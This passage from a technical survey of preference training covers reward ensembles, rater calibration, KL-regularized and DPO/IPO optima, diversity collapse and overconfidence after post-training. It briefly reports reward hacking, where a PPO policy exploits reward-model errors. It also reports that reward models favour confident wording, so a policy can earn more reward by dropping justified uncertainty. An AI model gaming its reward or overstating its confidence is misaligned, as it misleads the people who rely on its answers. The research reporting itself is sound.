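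A weighted set of reward functions can represent patterns that a single score can't. In the earlier job-offer cycle, for example, three equally weighted reward functions, one for each group's ranking, exactly reproduce all three two-thirds majorities.

The set doesn't have to be large. If a developer could pick k annotators at random and copy their preferences, the expected squared error on a pair with vote share p would be p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five functions would therefore be enough for an average squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of ten percentage points, regardless of population size. Finding a good set is harder. Halpern and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfect set, even for a single prompt with known vote shares.

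The method therefore trains the functions one at a time. The first learns to match the vote shares. Each later function trains on the residual, which is the vote share minus the current set's prediction, and the method then readjusts all the weights. If the first function chooses A for the job offer, the set predicts 100% for A. The residual is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, which pushes the second function toward B. Weights of 0.6 on the first function and 0.4 on the second would then match the votes.

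The researchers trained eight reward functions on each of four datasets, starting from Llama 3 8B. On new prompts, sets of two to four functions had a lower squared error than any single function could achieve by choosing one response in each pair. The gains tapered off after about six functions. The functions also ranked sample responses differently, so they weren't copies of one another.

The single function is a weak baseline, however, because the test counts its prediction as either 0% or 100%. On MultiPref, an average of 63% of annotators chose the majority's response, so the single function's squared error can't be lower than 0.37², or about 0.137. Two exactly opposite reward functions would predict 50% for every pair, which gives an error of at most 0.065, so they would pass this test without having learned anything about people's preferences. A fairer comparison would be a Bradley-Terry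 model that trains on vote shares and reports probabilities.

A set might include a function with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated set can remain fairly well calibrated after such outliers are removed, but the guarantee is weak where people disagree a lot. A function counts as an outlier only if it disagrees with annotators more than β times as often as the best possible function, plus a margin, and outliers can make up at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight. On MultiPref, even the best function disagrees with at least 37% of votes. With β = 3, no function can be an outlier, because it would have to disagree with more than 111% of votes. With β = 2, outliers could make up all of the weight under the guarantee.

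### Differences in how people use the scale

Some apparent disagreement in ratings comes from people using the same scale differently. Two people who both think an answer is decent may rate it 50 and 80 out of 100. A model that learns to predict the spread of such ratings would treat this difference as disagreement about the answer.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for these habits without retraining the reward model. The method fits a line for each rater:

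rating = slope × reward + offset

A rater with only a few ratings would get an unreliable line, so the method shrinks each slope and offset toward the average for all raters. The weight on the rater's own estimate is:

weight = variance between raters / (variance between raters + sampling variance of the estimate)

Suppose raters' offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points, and individual ratings have noise with a standard deviation of 20. After four ratings, the sampling variance is 400/4 = 100 and the weight is 100/(100 + 100), or one half. A rater who seems 20 points more generous than average gets a correction of 10 points. After 36 ratings, the weight is 0.9 and the correction is 18 points.

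Raj tested this on 1,394 people from PRISM, who had rated responses on a 100-point scale. The typical prediction error on new ratings was 25.52 points with one line for everybody. Fitting a separate line for each person reduced it to 23.73, and shrinkage reduced it further to 23.33, which is 8.58% below the shared line's error. Correcting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, while correcting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%.

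Most of the improvement therefore doesn't help predict which response a person prefers. An offset raises that person's ratings of A and B equally, so it cancels out of the comparison. A positive slope doesn't change the order of the responses either, and accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.34%. The slopes can still change how confident the predictions are. The loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%, but the median change was close to zero, so a minority of raters accounted for the gain.

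The correction also needed at least five ratings per person to beat the shared line, and it made predictions worse for 28.1% of people. Raj warns that it pulls people with few ratings most strongly toward the average, which could erase real differences if those people come disproportionately from underrepresented groups. Demographic data couldn't replace individual ratings. Gender was the only one of six characteristics with a statistically reliable link to the fitted lines, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets.

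### What training can do with a spread

Once a reward model predicts a mean and a standard deviation, a developer can penalize responses with a wide spread. Fang and colleagues do this by using a quantile of the predicted distribution as the reward:

reward at quantile q = μ + Φ⁻¹(q) × σ

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. At q = 50%, the reward is simply the mean. At q = 10%, it is μ − 1.28σ, the score that the response should exceed for 90% of people. The choice of q can change which response wins. For the two job-offer responses from the threshold example, the rewards are:

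| Quantile | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.38 | −5.52 |
| 50% | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| 90% | 2.59 | 4.51 |

Fang and colleagues ran two tests of the reward models they had trained on MultiPref. In the first, best-of-N selection, a small Llama model generated up to 64 responses to each of 500 prompts, and the reward model selected one. In the second, they trained the same Llama model on 20,000 prompts with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. A larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, evaluated the results of both tests.

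The models with thresholds chose better responses than the others in best-of-N selection, and lower quantiles gave better results than higher ones. In PPO, scores soon fell when the reward came from a plain mean-and-variance model or a single-score model trained on majority labels. The researchers attribute this to reward hacking, in which the policy learns to exploit errors in the reward model. Policies trained with the threshold models kept scoring well throughout.

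These results are good evidence that using a low quantile can protect against errors in the reward model. They provide little evidence about disputed responses, because UltraRM also gives each response a single score. That score can't show whether the selected responses satisfied more people or only avoided text that was hard for the reward model to score.

Penalizing variance can suppress answers that a minority values, as it does in the earlier population where 60% slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. A has an average utility of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49. B has an average utility of 4, but its standard deviation is 4.90 because some people like it so much. The mean favors B, but any quantile below about 22% favors A.

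The same penalty can also protect a minority. Suppose response C is worth 2 to 90% of people and −6 to the other 10%, perhaps because it insults them, while response D is worth 1 to everyone. C has the higher mean, 1.2, but its standard deviation is 2.4, so a 10% quantile favors D. Variance treats unusually high and unusually low reactions alike, so it can't distinguish the two situations. A reliable distribution over ratings could, and a developer could then penalize a response only for the share of people expected to rate it very low. When the threshold models use labels from Skywork or DeepSeek, nobody has shown that a wide spread reflects a minority's opinion.

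Developers can also set disputed cases aside. Zhang and colleagues used their rating classifier to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. They averaged its disagreement measure over five models' responses to each prompt and read the 50 highest-ranked prompts. In 21 of them, some responses complied and others refused, and in eight, the request was underspecified. The benchmark's judge always preferred the response that complied, which penalizes a developer who chose a stricter policy. They didn't report how common such cases are among the other prompts, so the test doesn't show how much the classifier narrowed the search.

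If a developer has data on each user, it can personalize the reward model instead of compromising between users. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, argue that a reward function that ignores differences between people is probably a bad choice when disagreement is likely. They study how to learn a reward function that developers can adapt to a particular user. But *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) warns that better personal reward models don't necessarily produce better policies, and that reinforcement learning for each user is computationally infeasible at scale.

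Using a set of reward functions takes fewer resources and still gives users a choice. Halpern and colleagues propose training one policy for each function, then letting users pick a policy, showing them answers from several, or sampling a policy according to its weight. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, sampling would give 40% of users the questions about the job offer, but those might not be the users who wanted them.

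## How optimizing the score turns a narrow majority into near-certainty

Even if a reward model gives the job-offer pair a margin of 0.405, which exactly matches the 60–40 split among annotators, a policy trained on its scores can still write response A almost every time. Training raises the policy's average score, and nothing in the objective favors reproducing the split. Only the KL penalty limits this shift, and its effect is weaker than it appears.

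### The best policy for a given score

Consider a policy that can write only A or B. Moving a little probability from B to A raises the average reward in proportion to the margin, z. It also raises the KL penalty, in proportion to:

β × [ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − ln(π(B)/π_ref(B))]

Here π is a response's probability under the policy, and π_ref is its probability under the reference model. The shift toward A pays off until this quantity equals z, which gives:

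π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × e^(z/β)

The policy's odds of writing A are the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(z/β). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the solution for any number of responses:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) includes a short proof that no other policy does as well as this solution on the training objective. The objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the solution, and that divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical.

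If the reference model writes A and B equally often, the odds of A are simply e^(z/β). The table shows how often the best policy writes A, first with scores that match the split and then with scores learned from five-person majority labels, which inflate the margin to 0.766:

| β | Margin 0.405 (vote shares) | Margin 0.766 (majority labels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 98% |
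| 0.1 | 98.3% | 99.95% |

At β = 0.1, the policy writes B about once in 59 responses, although 40% of people prefer it. With majority labels, it writes B about once in 2,100. The policy can therefore be far more one-sided than the annotators even when the reward model is perfectly calibrated.

The penalty is weak because it stays small even if the policy drops B altogether. If the reference model writes each response half the time, a policy that always writes A has a KL of ln 2, or 0.69. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.07, while the average reward rises by 0.20. Rafailov and colleagues expect the KL term to preserve diversity as well as limit drift, but a β large enough to limit drift may be much too small to preserve diversity.

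When β is small, which response scores higher matters much more than the size of the gap. This is partly why *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* tests only how its reward functions order responses. Penalizing the variance of a score can change which response scores highest, but it doesn't stop that response from taking nearly all the probability.

### When the reference model already leans one way

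Even at β = 1, the policy matches the vote shares only if the reference model is equally likely to write A or B. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that real reference models are biased, and that the KL penalty passes this bias on to the policy. If the reference model writes A 90% of the time, the best policy at β = 1 writes it 93% of the time. If the reference model writes A 10% of the time, the best policy writes it only 14% of the time, although most people prefer it.

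Lowering β reduces the reference model's influence but exaggerates the majority preference. In the second case, lowering β to 0.1 raises the share of A from 14% to 86%. In the first case, no value of β can bring A's share down to 60%, because the reward for A can only raise it.

Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the policy practically ignores the minority. Without any penalty, even a 51% majority is enough to cause it. It can also happen with the penalty, because a response that the reference model almost never writes will stay rare unless its reward is large enough to make up for that.

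To see how common such lopsided starting points are, the team sampled two responses per prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model usually assigned one response a far higher probability than the other, whereas the reward model's predicted preferences were much less extreme.

This comparison probably overstates the problem. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so length alone can create huge ratios, as the researchers acknowledge. If each token has a probability of about one half, a response ten tokens longer is about 1,000 times less probable. But there are also far more ways to word a long response, so a model may give any particular recommendation a tiny probability and still recommend something in most of its answers.

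### Replacing the penalty to match the votes

Xiao and colleagues propose a different objective, preference matching:

maximize: average of [r(y) − ln π(y)]

The second term averages to the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. With no reference model in the formula, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to e^r(y). The odds of A over B are then 1.5, or exactly 60–40. The team found this term by working backward from the desired policy, which leads to a differential equation for the regularizer. They prove that no other term of this kind matches the votes, except variants that leave the best policy unchanged.

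The proof assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses and that training finds the best one. It also assumes that the reward model accurately predicts people's choices, using the Bradley-Terry model's extension to many responses.

That extension treats every wording as a separate response, which skews how often the policy gives each kind of advice. Suppose there are ten ways to word a recommendation for every way to word a set of questions, and 60% of people prefer any recommendation to any set of questions. The matching policy would then give a recommendation 94% of the time instead of 60%, even though the odds between any two individual responses are right.

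Nonsense causes a similar problem, because most possible strings of tokens are meaningless and the formula gives each of them some probability. When the team trained OPT-1.3B this way, its perplexity, which measures how unpredictable each token is, rose to about 2,300, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. They therefore applied the entropy term only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

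They tested this conditional version with a reward model trained on HH-RLHF. For two sampled responses to each prompt, they measured the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities and the reward model's predicted preference. At β = 1, the average divergence for Llama-2-7B was 2.23 with standard RLHF and 1.57 with the conditional version, about 29% lower. The largest reduction for OPT-1.3B was 41%.

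The method moved the policy closer to the reward model's preferences on sampled pairs, but a large mismatch remained, and the test used the reward model's predictions, not people's votes, as its target. The method also made the Llama responses less varied by the study's own measure, entropy, which fell from 1.05 to 0.79. Their average length grew from 108 tokens to 254.

### Training the policy directly on preference pairs

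Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best policy to express the score in terms of the policy itself:

r(y) = β × ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β × ln Z

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels out of the margin. What remains is βh, where h is how far training has moved the log odds of A over B from the reference model's. Substituting βh into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss that trains the policy directly:

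loss when A is preferred = −ln σ(βh)

Here σ is the logistic function. With a hard label, this loss keeps falling as h grows, as a reward model's does, so the policy that minimizes it never writes B. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that β can't prevent this. With a larger β, a smaller shift produces the same margin, but no finite margin minimizes the loss.

A developer also gets hard labels when people disagree but only one of them votes on each pair. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) describes the risk of mistaking one recorded comparison for certainty as common when data is finite.

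Standard RLHF has some protection because regularization and early stopping keep the reward model's margins finite, and those margins carry over to the policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection because it has no separate reward model. Early stopping still keeps a real DPO policy from reaching the limit, but the policy's confidence then depends on when training ends.

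Their alternative is the squared loss of Identity Preference Optimization (IPO):

loss when A is preferred = (h − 1/(2β))²

Training stops once h reaches its target of 1/(2β), so the outcome depends on β even with hard labels. (Raheja and Pochhi's version has a target twice as large.) Another remedy is label smoothing, which replaces the hard label in the DPO loss with a value such as 0.9. Training then stops when βh reaches ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

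The following table applies these methods to a pair that the reference model writes equally often, and shows how often the best policy writes A instead of B:

| Method | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, hard label for A | approaches 100% | approaches 100% |
| DPO, label smoothed to 0.9 | 90% | over 99.9999% |
| DPO, 60% vote share | 60% | 98.3% |
| IPO, hard label for A | 62% | 99.3% |
| IPO, individual votes split 60–40 | 52% | 73% |

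Label smoothing makes the target finite, but at β = 0.1 the difference hardly matters. It also treats a 3–2 vote and a unanimous one alike. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) instead uses a soft preference for each pair, so the size of the target depends on the strength of the preference. But even exact vote shares produce a 98.3% policy at β = 0.1, because DPO then has the same optimum as standard RLHF. (With more than two responses, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO trained on vote shares still has a single best policy, though generally not one with a simple formula.)

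IPO with individual votes is less extreme because its target rises linearly with the vote share rather than with the log odds. In this two-response example, β = 0.25 gives probabilities close to the vote shares: 60% for a 60–40 split and 83% for a 90–10 split.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a fixed target may be too small to reverse the reference model's ranking. If the reference model writes B 90% of the time and everybody prefers A, IPO at β = 1 stops when the policy writes A only 15% of the time.

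Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO on three abstract options. The data contained one vote for each pair, in which the first option beat the other two and the second beat the third. DPO put all its probability on the first option at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. This confirms the mathematics, but the experiment didn't involve a language model.

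### How much variety models lose

The formulas describe the best possible policy, which real training may never reach. Researchers can check what happens in practice by sampling many answers to the same prompt at each stage of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) did this for 13 versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, converted each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the average distance between answers.

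The table shows how much each training stage changed this diversity, in percentage points of the base model's level:

| Model line | Fine-tuning on sample answers | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

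By another of the study's measures, the 16 answers were equivalent to about 3.4 distinct answers before training and 1.8 afterward. The wording didn't become more uniform in the same way. In story writing, for example, the Think model used a wider range of phrases than the base model, but its stories were more alike.

Most of the loss of diversity in both the Think and Instruct lines came before preference training. The Think line was trained on examples from only two other models, which probably explains its steep early drop. The Instruct line started from the Think line's fine-tuned model and regained some diversity when it was trained on examples from a wider range of sources. DPO then accounted for about a third of the Instruct line's total loss. Some of the preference pairs used in DPO came from GPT models' judgments, so that third doesn't measure the effect of human votes.

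Other studies disagree about which training stage reduces diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarizes research in which fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites results from NoveltyBench, a 2025 test of how many different answers models produce, in which each successive stage reduced diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuned models can be more varied than the data they are trained to imitate, depending on the model and dataset. The training examples seem to matter at least as much as the method.

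Lower diversity isn't always a loss, because some of the base model's variety consists of mistakes. To exclude these, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among only the correct answers on tasks with checkable answers. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the drop in diversity remained, so most of it was real narrowing. On a set of programming problems, only 38% remained. Research summarized in *Character-Name Concentration* found that after training, 40–79% of questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, produced answers with only one meaning. That could be good if the meaning is true.

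The evidence of a problem is stronger on contested topics. On prompts from PRISM, many of which concern values and controversies, the Think model's answers were 78% less diverse than the base model's. It still sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same prompt, which could reflect different points of view or inconsistency. The Instruct model's answers mostly stopped contradicting each other, so its positions had converged as well as its phrasing.

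### Separating the causes

None of these experiments trained otherwise identical policies on vote shares and on majority labels, so they can't show how much of the lost variety comes from the way developers merge votes. The formula for the best policy at least shows how large each effect could be. Take the job-offer pair with accurate scores, β = 1 and a balanced reference model, so that the policy writes A 60% of the time. Changing one thing at a time gives:

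| Change | How often the policy writes A |
|---|---|
| Majority labels from five people | 68% |
| Reference model writes A 70% of the time | 78% |
| Reward model predicts an 80–20 split | 80% |
| β lowered to 0.1 | 98.3% |

The third row is realistic, since the reward model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave its favored response about an 80% chance of being preferred on disputed pairs. Lowering β has the largest effect in this example, and it also magnifies any error in the margin. At β = 0.1, the same overconfident reward model would produce a policy that writes B about once in a million responses.

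Another possible cause is typicality bias, people's tendency to prefer familiar, typical text. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse*, annotators favor responses to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the responses are equally correct. A perfectly accurate reward model would learn this preference too.

Optimization can amplify a slight bias in annotators' choices. Suppose two answers are equally good, the reference model writes the more typical one 70% of the time, and 54% of annotators choose it because it sounds more familiar. At β = 0.1, the best policy writes the more typical answer 92% of the time. More accurate labels wouldn't help, because the 54% already reflects what people chose.

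*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a workaround called verbalized sampling. The user might ask for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then pick one at random according to those probabilities. This may help because a model can state a distribution correctly without sampling from it. Hu and colleagues report that a model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time can repeat that figure, but its simulated tosses don't match it. Even so, the stated probabilities may not match people's preferences.

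Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone, but their evidence is narrower than that conclusion. When they turned off the Think model's reasoning, its answers stayed just as uniform and many got worse. They didn't test prompts that ask for several answers at once.

### When one answer is what people want

Preference training is often meant to narrow a model's range of answers. Rafailov and colleagues note that a model shouldn't repeat a misconception in half of its answers just because half of people believe it. They also want a coding assistant to favor the rare high-quality code in its training data over the common mistakes. In the Olmo 3 study, the trained models' stories had lost 63% of their diversity, but a model acting as judge still preferred them to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

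The argument for always giving the majority's answer has some force even for matters of taste. If 60% of users want a recommendation about the job offer and the rest want questions, a policy that always gives a recommendation satisfies 60% of them. A policy that gives recommendations 60% of the time and asks questions 40% of the time, without knowing who wants which, satisfies 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. Matching the vote shares therefore satisfies fewer users overall, but the minority sometimes gets the answer it wants.

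The case for variety is stronger when people see more than one answer. A writer who asks for ten plots gains little from ten versions of the same one, and a million users with similar dilemmas may all get the same advice. Variety is also essential when a model is used to represent a population. Hu and colleagues cite research in which models answered survey questions about politics and morality with almost no variation.

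Hu and colleagues also consider the objection that users want the single best answer and often prefer a confident tone. They reply that developers still need reliable uncertainty estimates to decide when one answer is enough, whether or not users see them. A policy with a low β doesn't provide such an estimate for disputed questions. Its 98% reflects the training settings as much as the annotators' votes, so nobody should read it as a 98% consensus. (Whether preference training also makes models overconfident about facts is a separate question.)

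Raising β for every prompt would make some factual errors more common. Suppose 95% of annotators recognize the correct answer to a factual question, and the reference model is equally likely to give the right answer or the wrong one. At β = 1, the best policy gives the wrong answer one time in 20. At β = 0.1, it almost never does, so the same setting that suppresses the answers a 40% minority prefers on matters of taste also removes factual mistakes.

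Xiao and colleagues accept this and say that a policy needs to match the votes only on prompts without a single correct answer. A developer would therefore have to identify those prompts before training, and can't do so from the vote shares alone.

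## Overconfidence about facts after preference training

The job-offer question has no correct answer, so a policy that writes response A 98% of the time when people split 60–40 makes no factual mistake. On a question of fact, putting that much probability on one answer can be an error. If a model gives its answers a 98% probability and only 80% of them are right, people who rely on it will check too little. Researchers often blame this overconfidence on post-training, which is all the stages after a model has learned to continue text. There is strong evidence that post-training harms calibration to correctness, but much weaker evidence that preference training in particular is responsible.

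### Before and after post-training

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 is a standard reference for the claim that base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and post-trained models are not. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, cite it and repeat the comparison on six open models. They used MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects with four options per question, and took the probability that each model gave to each option as its confidence. They ran the post-trained models twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once in chat format, with markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. The table shows the ECE:

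| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Calibration got worse in all six models, although accuracy rose by about five percentage points on average. Average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.22, and more than four fifths of the increase appeared even with the plain prompt, so the chat format is only a minor cause. But each post-trained model had been through several kinds of training, and the comparison covers only the models before and after all of it, so it can't show which stage made calibration worse.

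Models are also overconfident when they state their confidence in words. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probability that their answers were right. The models' average confidence was 88%, but their average accuracy was 79%. These models are at least a generation old, so the nine-point gap may not hold for current ones.

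The gap between confidence and accuracy also depends on how hard the questions are. Models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the LSAT, a law school entrance exam, where they got only 58.6% right. On easy science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It can arise without any bias toward certainty, since a model whose confidence was always 85% would look overconfident on a hard test and underconfident on an easy one.

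The team wrote a test called LifeEval to vary only the difficulty of the questions. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probability comes from American life tables. For the one-year range, the models' stated probability averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%.

Across all the ranges, six ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and a 52.8% chance of being right. Five models marketed as reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence and a 54.2% chance of being right. The two groups guessed about equally well, so the reasoning models were better calibrated mainly because they were less confident. Post-training evidently doesn't always leave a model's stated confidence too high.

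### Reward models that prefer confident wording

Preference training could directly cause overconfidence if the reward model gives higher scores to answers that sound sure. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, using nearly 3,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench. They added an instruction to rate one's confidence from 0 to 10, then attached a random high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) rating to each response. The response text stayed the same, so any change in its score came from the rating.

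They tested ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 separate ratings, and Tulu 2, a policy trained with DPO, whose probabilities also imply a score for each response:

| Test | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Better response wins, with no ratings attached | 92% | 75% |
| Better response scores higher with a high rating than a low one | 97% | 60% |
| Worse response scores higher with a high rating than a low one | 87% | 59% |
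| Better response with a low rating beats worse response with a high one | 41% | 64% |

ArmoRM gave higher scores to both good and bad responses when they expressed high confidence. This is arguably justified for good responses, but not for bad ones. The attached confidence score was enough to make ArmoRM choose the worse response in most pairs. Tulu 2 had the same bias, but it was much weaker.

Preference data rarely includes stated confidence, so the ratings were in an unfamiliar format, and a reward model might treat "Confidence: 2" as a bad grade. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used a more natural hedge, beginning some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They scored the answers with five reward models, including the top model on the newer RewardBench 2. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the hedge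 was on the correct answer instead, the models' accuracy at scoring it above a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. A policy trained on such scores can get a higher reward by leaving out expressions of uncertainty, whether or not the uncertainty is justified.

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. The first, PPO-M, gives the reward model some extra training on responses with ratings attached:

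loss = −ln σ(chosen with high rating − chosen with low rating) − ln σ(rejected with low rating − rejected with high rating)

Each phrase in the formula stands for a score. The loss trains the reward model to score a chosen response higher when it comes with a high confidence rating, and a rejected response higher when it comes with a low one. Before this training, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B gave 94% of rejected responses a higher score with the high rating than with the low one. Afterward it did so for 38%, while its accuracy on ordinary pairs barely changed.

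The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence from the response, scores what remains, and adjusts the result:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − running average of past rewards) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If a response scores one point above average, stating 0.9 adds 0.8 to its reward and stating 0.1 subtracts 0.8. If it scores one point below average, the signs reverse.

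The table shows the ECE of Llama 3 8B's stated confidence when it reasoned before answering. "PPO with ratings" is ordinary PPO in which some training prompts ask for a confidence rating.

| Test | Before PPO | PPO | PPO with ratings | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 0.437 | 0.257 | 0.255 | 0.191 | 0.155 |
| Science (SciQ) | 0.094 | 0.086 | 0.127 | 0.039 | 0.018 |
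| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.193 | 0.177 | 0.265 | 0.156 | 0.117 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.444 | 0.473 | 0.554 | 0.428 | 0.329 |

Ordinary PPO did not consistently worsen calibration in Leng and colleagues' full results, although they write that it did. Across two models, six tests and two styles of prompt, ECE rose in only 11 of 24 cases. When some training prompts asked for ratings, it rose in 15. This makes sense if the reward model is the cause, because its higher scores for high ratings can only influence a policy that states ratings during training. The corrections lowered ECE relative to ordinary PPO, in all 24 cases for PPO-C and in 23 for PPO-M.

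However, neither correction specifically rewards a model for reporting 70% confidence when that is its actual confidence. PPO-C's adjustment is proportional to s − 0.5, where s is the stated confidence, so if the expected score is even slightly above average, the policy does best by claiming complete certainty.

Fein and colleagues reduce the bias without retraining the reward model. They average the lists of numbers that the model computes for hedged answers, do the same for direct answers, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction that represents hedging. They then remove the component along that direction from each new response's list before the model computes a score. The penalty for hedging shrank in all five models, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1% on average. They didn't train a chatbot with the corrected scores, so we don't know how much doing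 so would improve its calibration.

### Matching frequencies or maximizing reward

A reward model with no taste for confident wording could still produce an overconfident policy, because maximizing a reward treats probabilities differently from imitating data. Suppose that, among questions a model can't tell apart, "yes" is correct 70% of the time. Let q be the probability that the model gives to "yes". The average loss when it learns from correct answers, and the average reward when it earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, are:

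loss = −0.7 × ln q − 0.3 × ln(1 − q)

reward = 0.7 × q + 0.3 × (1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The loss is lowest at q = 0.7, so imitation teaches the model the true frequency. The reward keeps rising until q = 1. (A KL penalty stops it short of that, but only just if β is small.)

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested this argument on Qwen3-4B. They trained three versions on the same data, one with supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, one with DPO and one with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same question. For multiple-choice tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen option. For open-ended ones, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "yes". These are averages over seven tasks, where AUROC is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one:

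| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning produced by far the best-calibrated model, and this calibration made the model more useful. Xie and colleagues had each model look up documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. As they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of trivia questions for which the fine-tuned model looked up documents rose from 2% to 84%. For the starting model, the share rose only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all its confidence values were close to 0 or 1.

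But the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning or DPO makes calibration worse. Calibration error (ECE) fell with both, partly because accuracy rose, and only DPO lowered the AUROC. Alibaba had already trained the starting model with reinforcement learning, so most of the sharpening may have happened before the experiment began. The training data also came from the same seven tasks as the tests and included examples of the model judging its own answers, which is close to training it directly for calibration.

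In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on tasks they hadn't used in training. They trained three Qwen3 models to answer common-sense questions or to judge whether prompts were safe. On CommonsenseQA, the largest model's ECE was 16.8% before training, 6.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 14.8% after GRPO. Its accuracy was higher after GRPO (83.8%) than after supervised fine-tuning (81.3%).

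They attribute this to a reasoning model settling the question before it reaches the answer. They sampled 64 responses per question from the starting models, and in at least 94% of them the final answer had a probability above 0.99. They then replaced a response's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer at least 92% of the time and was still almost certain of it. The probability of the final answer therefore measures how clearly the reasoning points to it, and is a poor measure of whether the reasoning is right.

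The supervised models answered immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first, so the gap in calibration between them may come from the reasoning as much as from the reward. The same caution applies to any study that measures a reasoning model's confidence from its last word.

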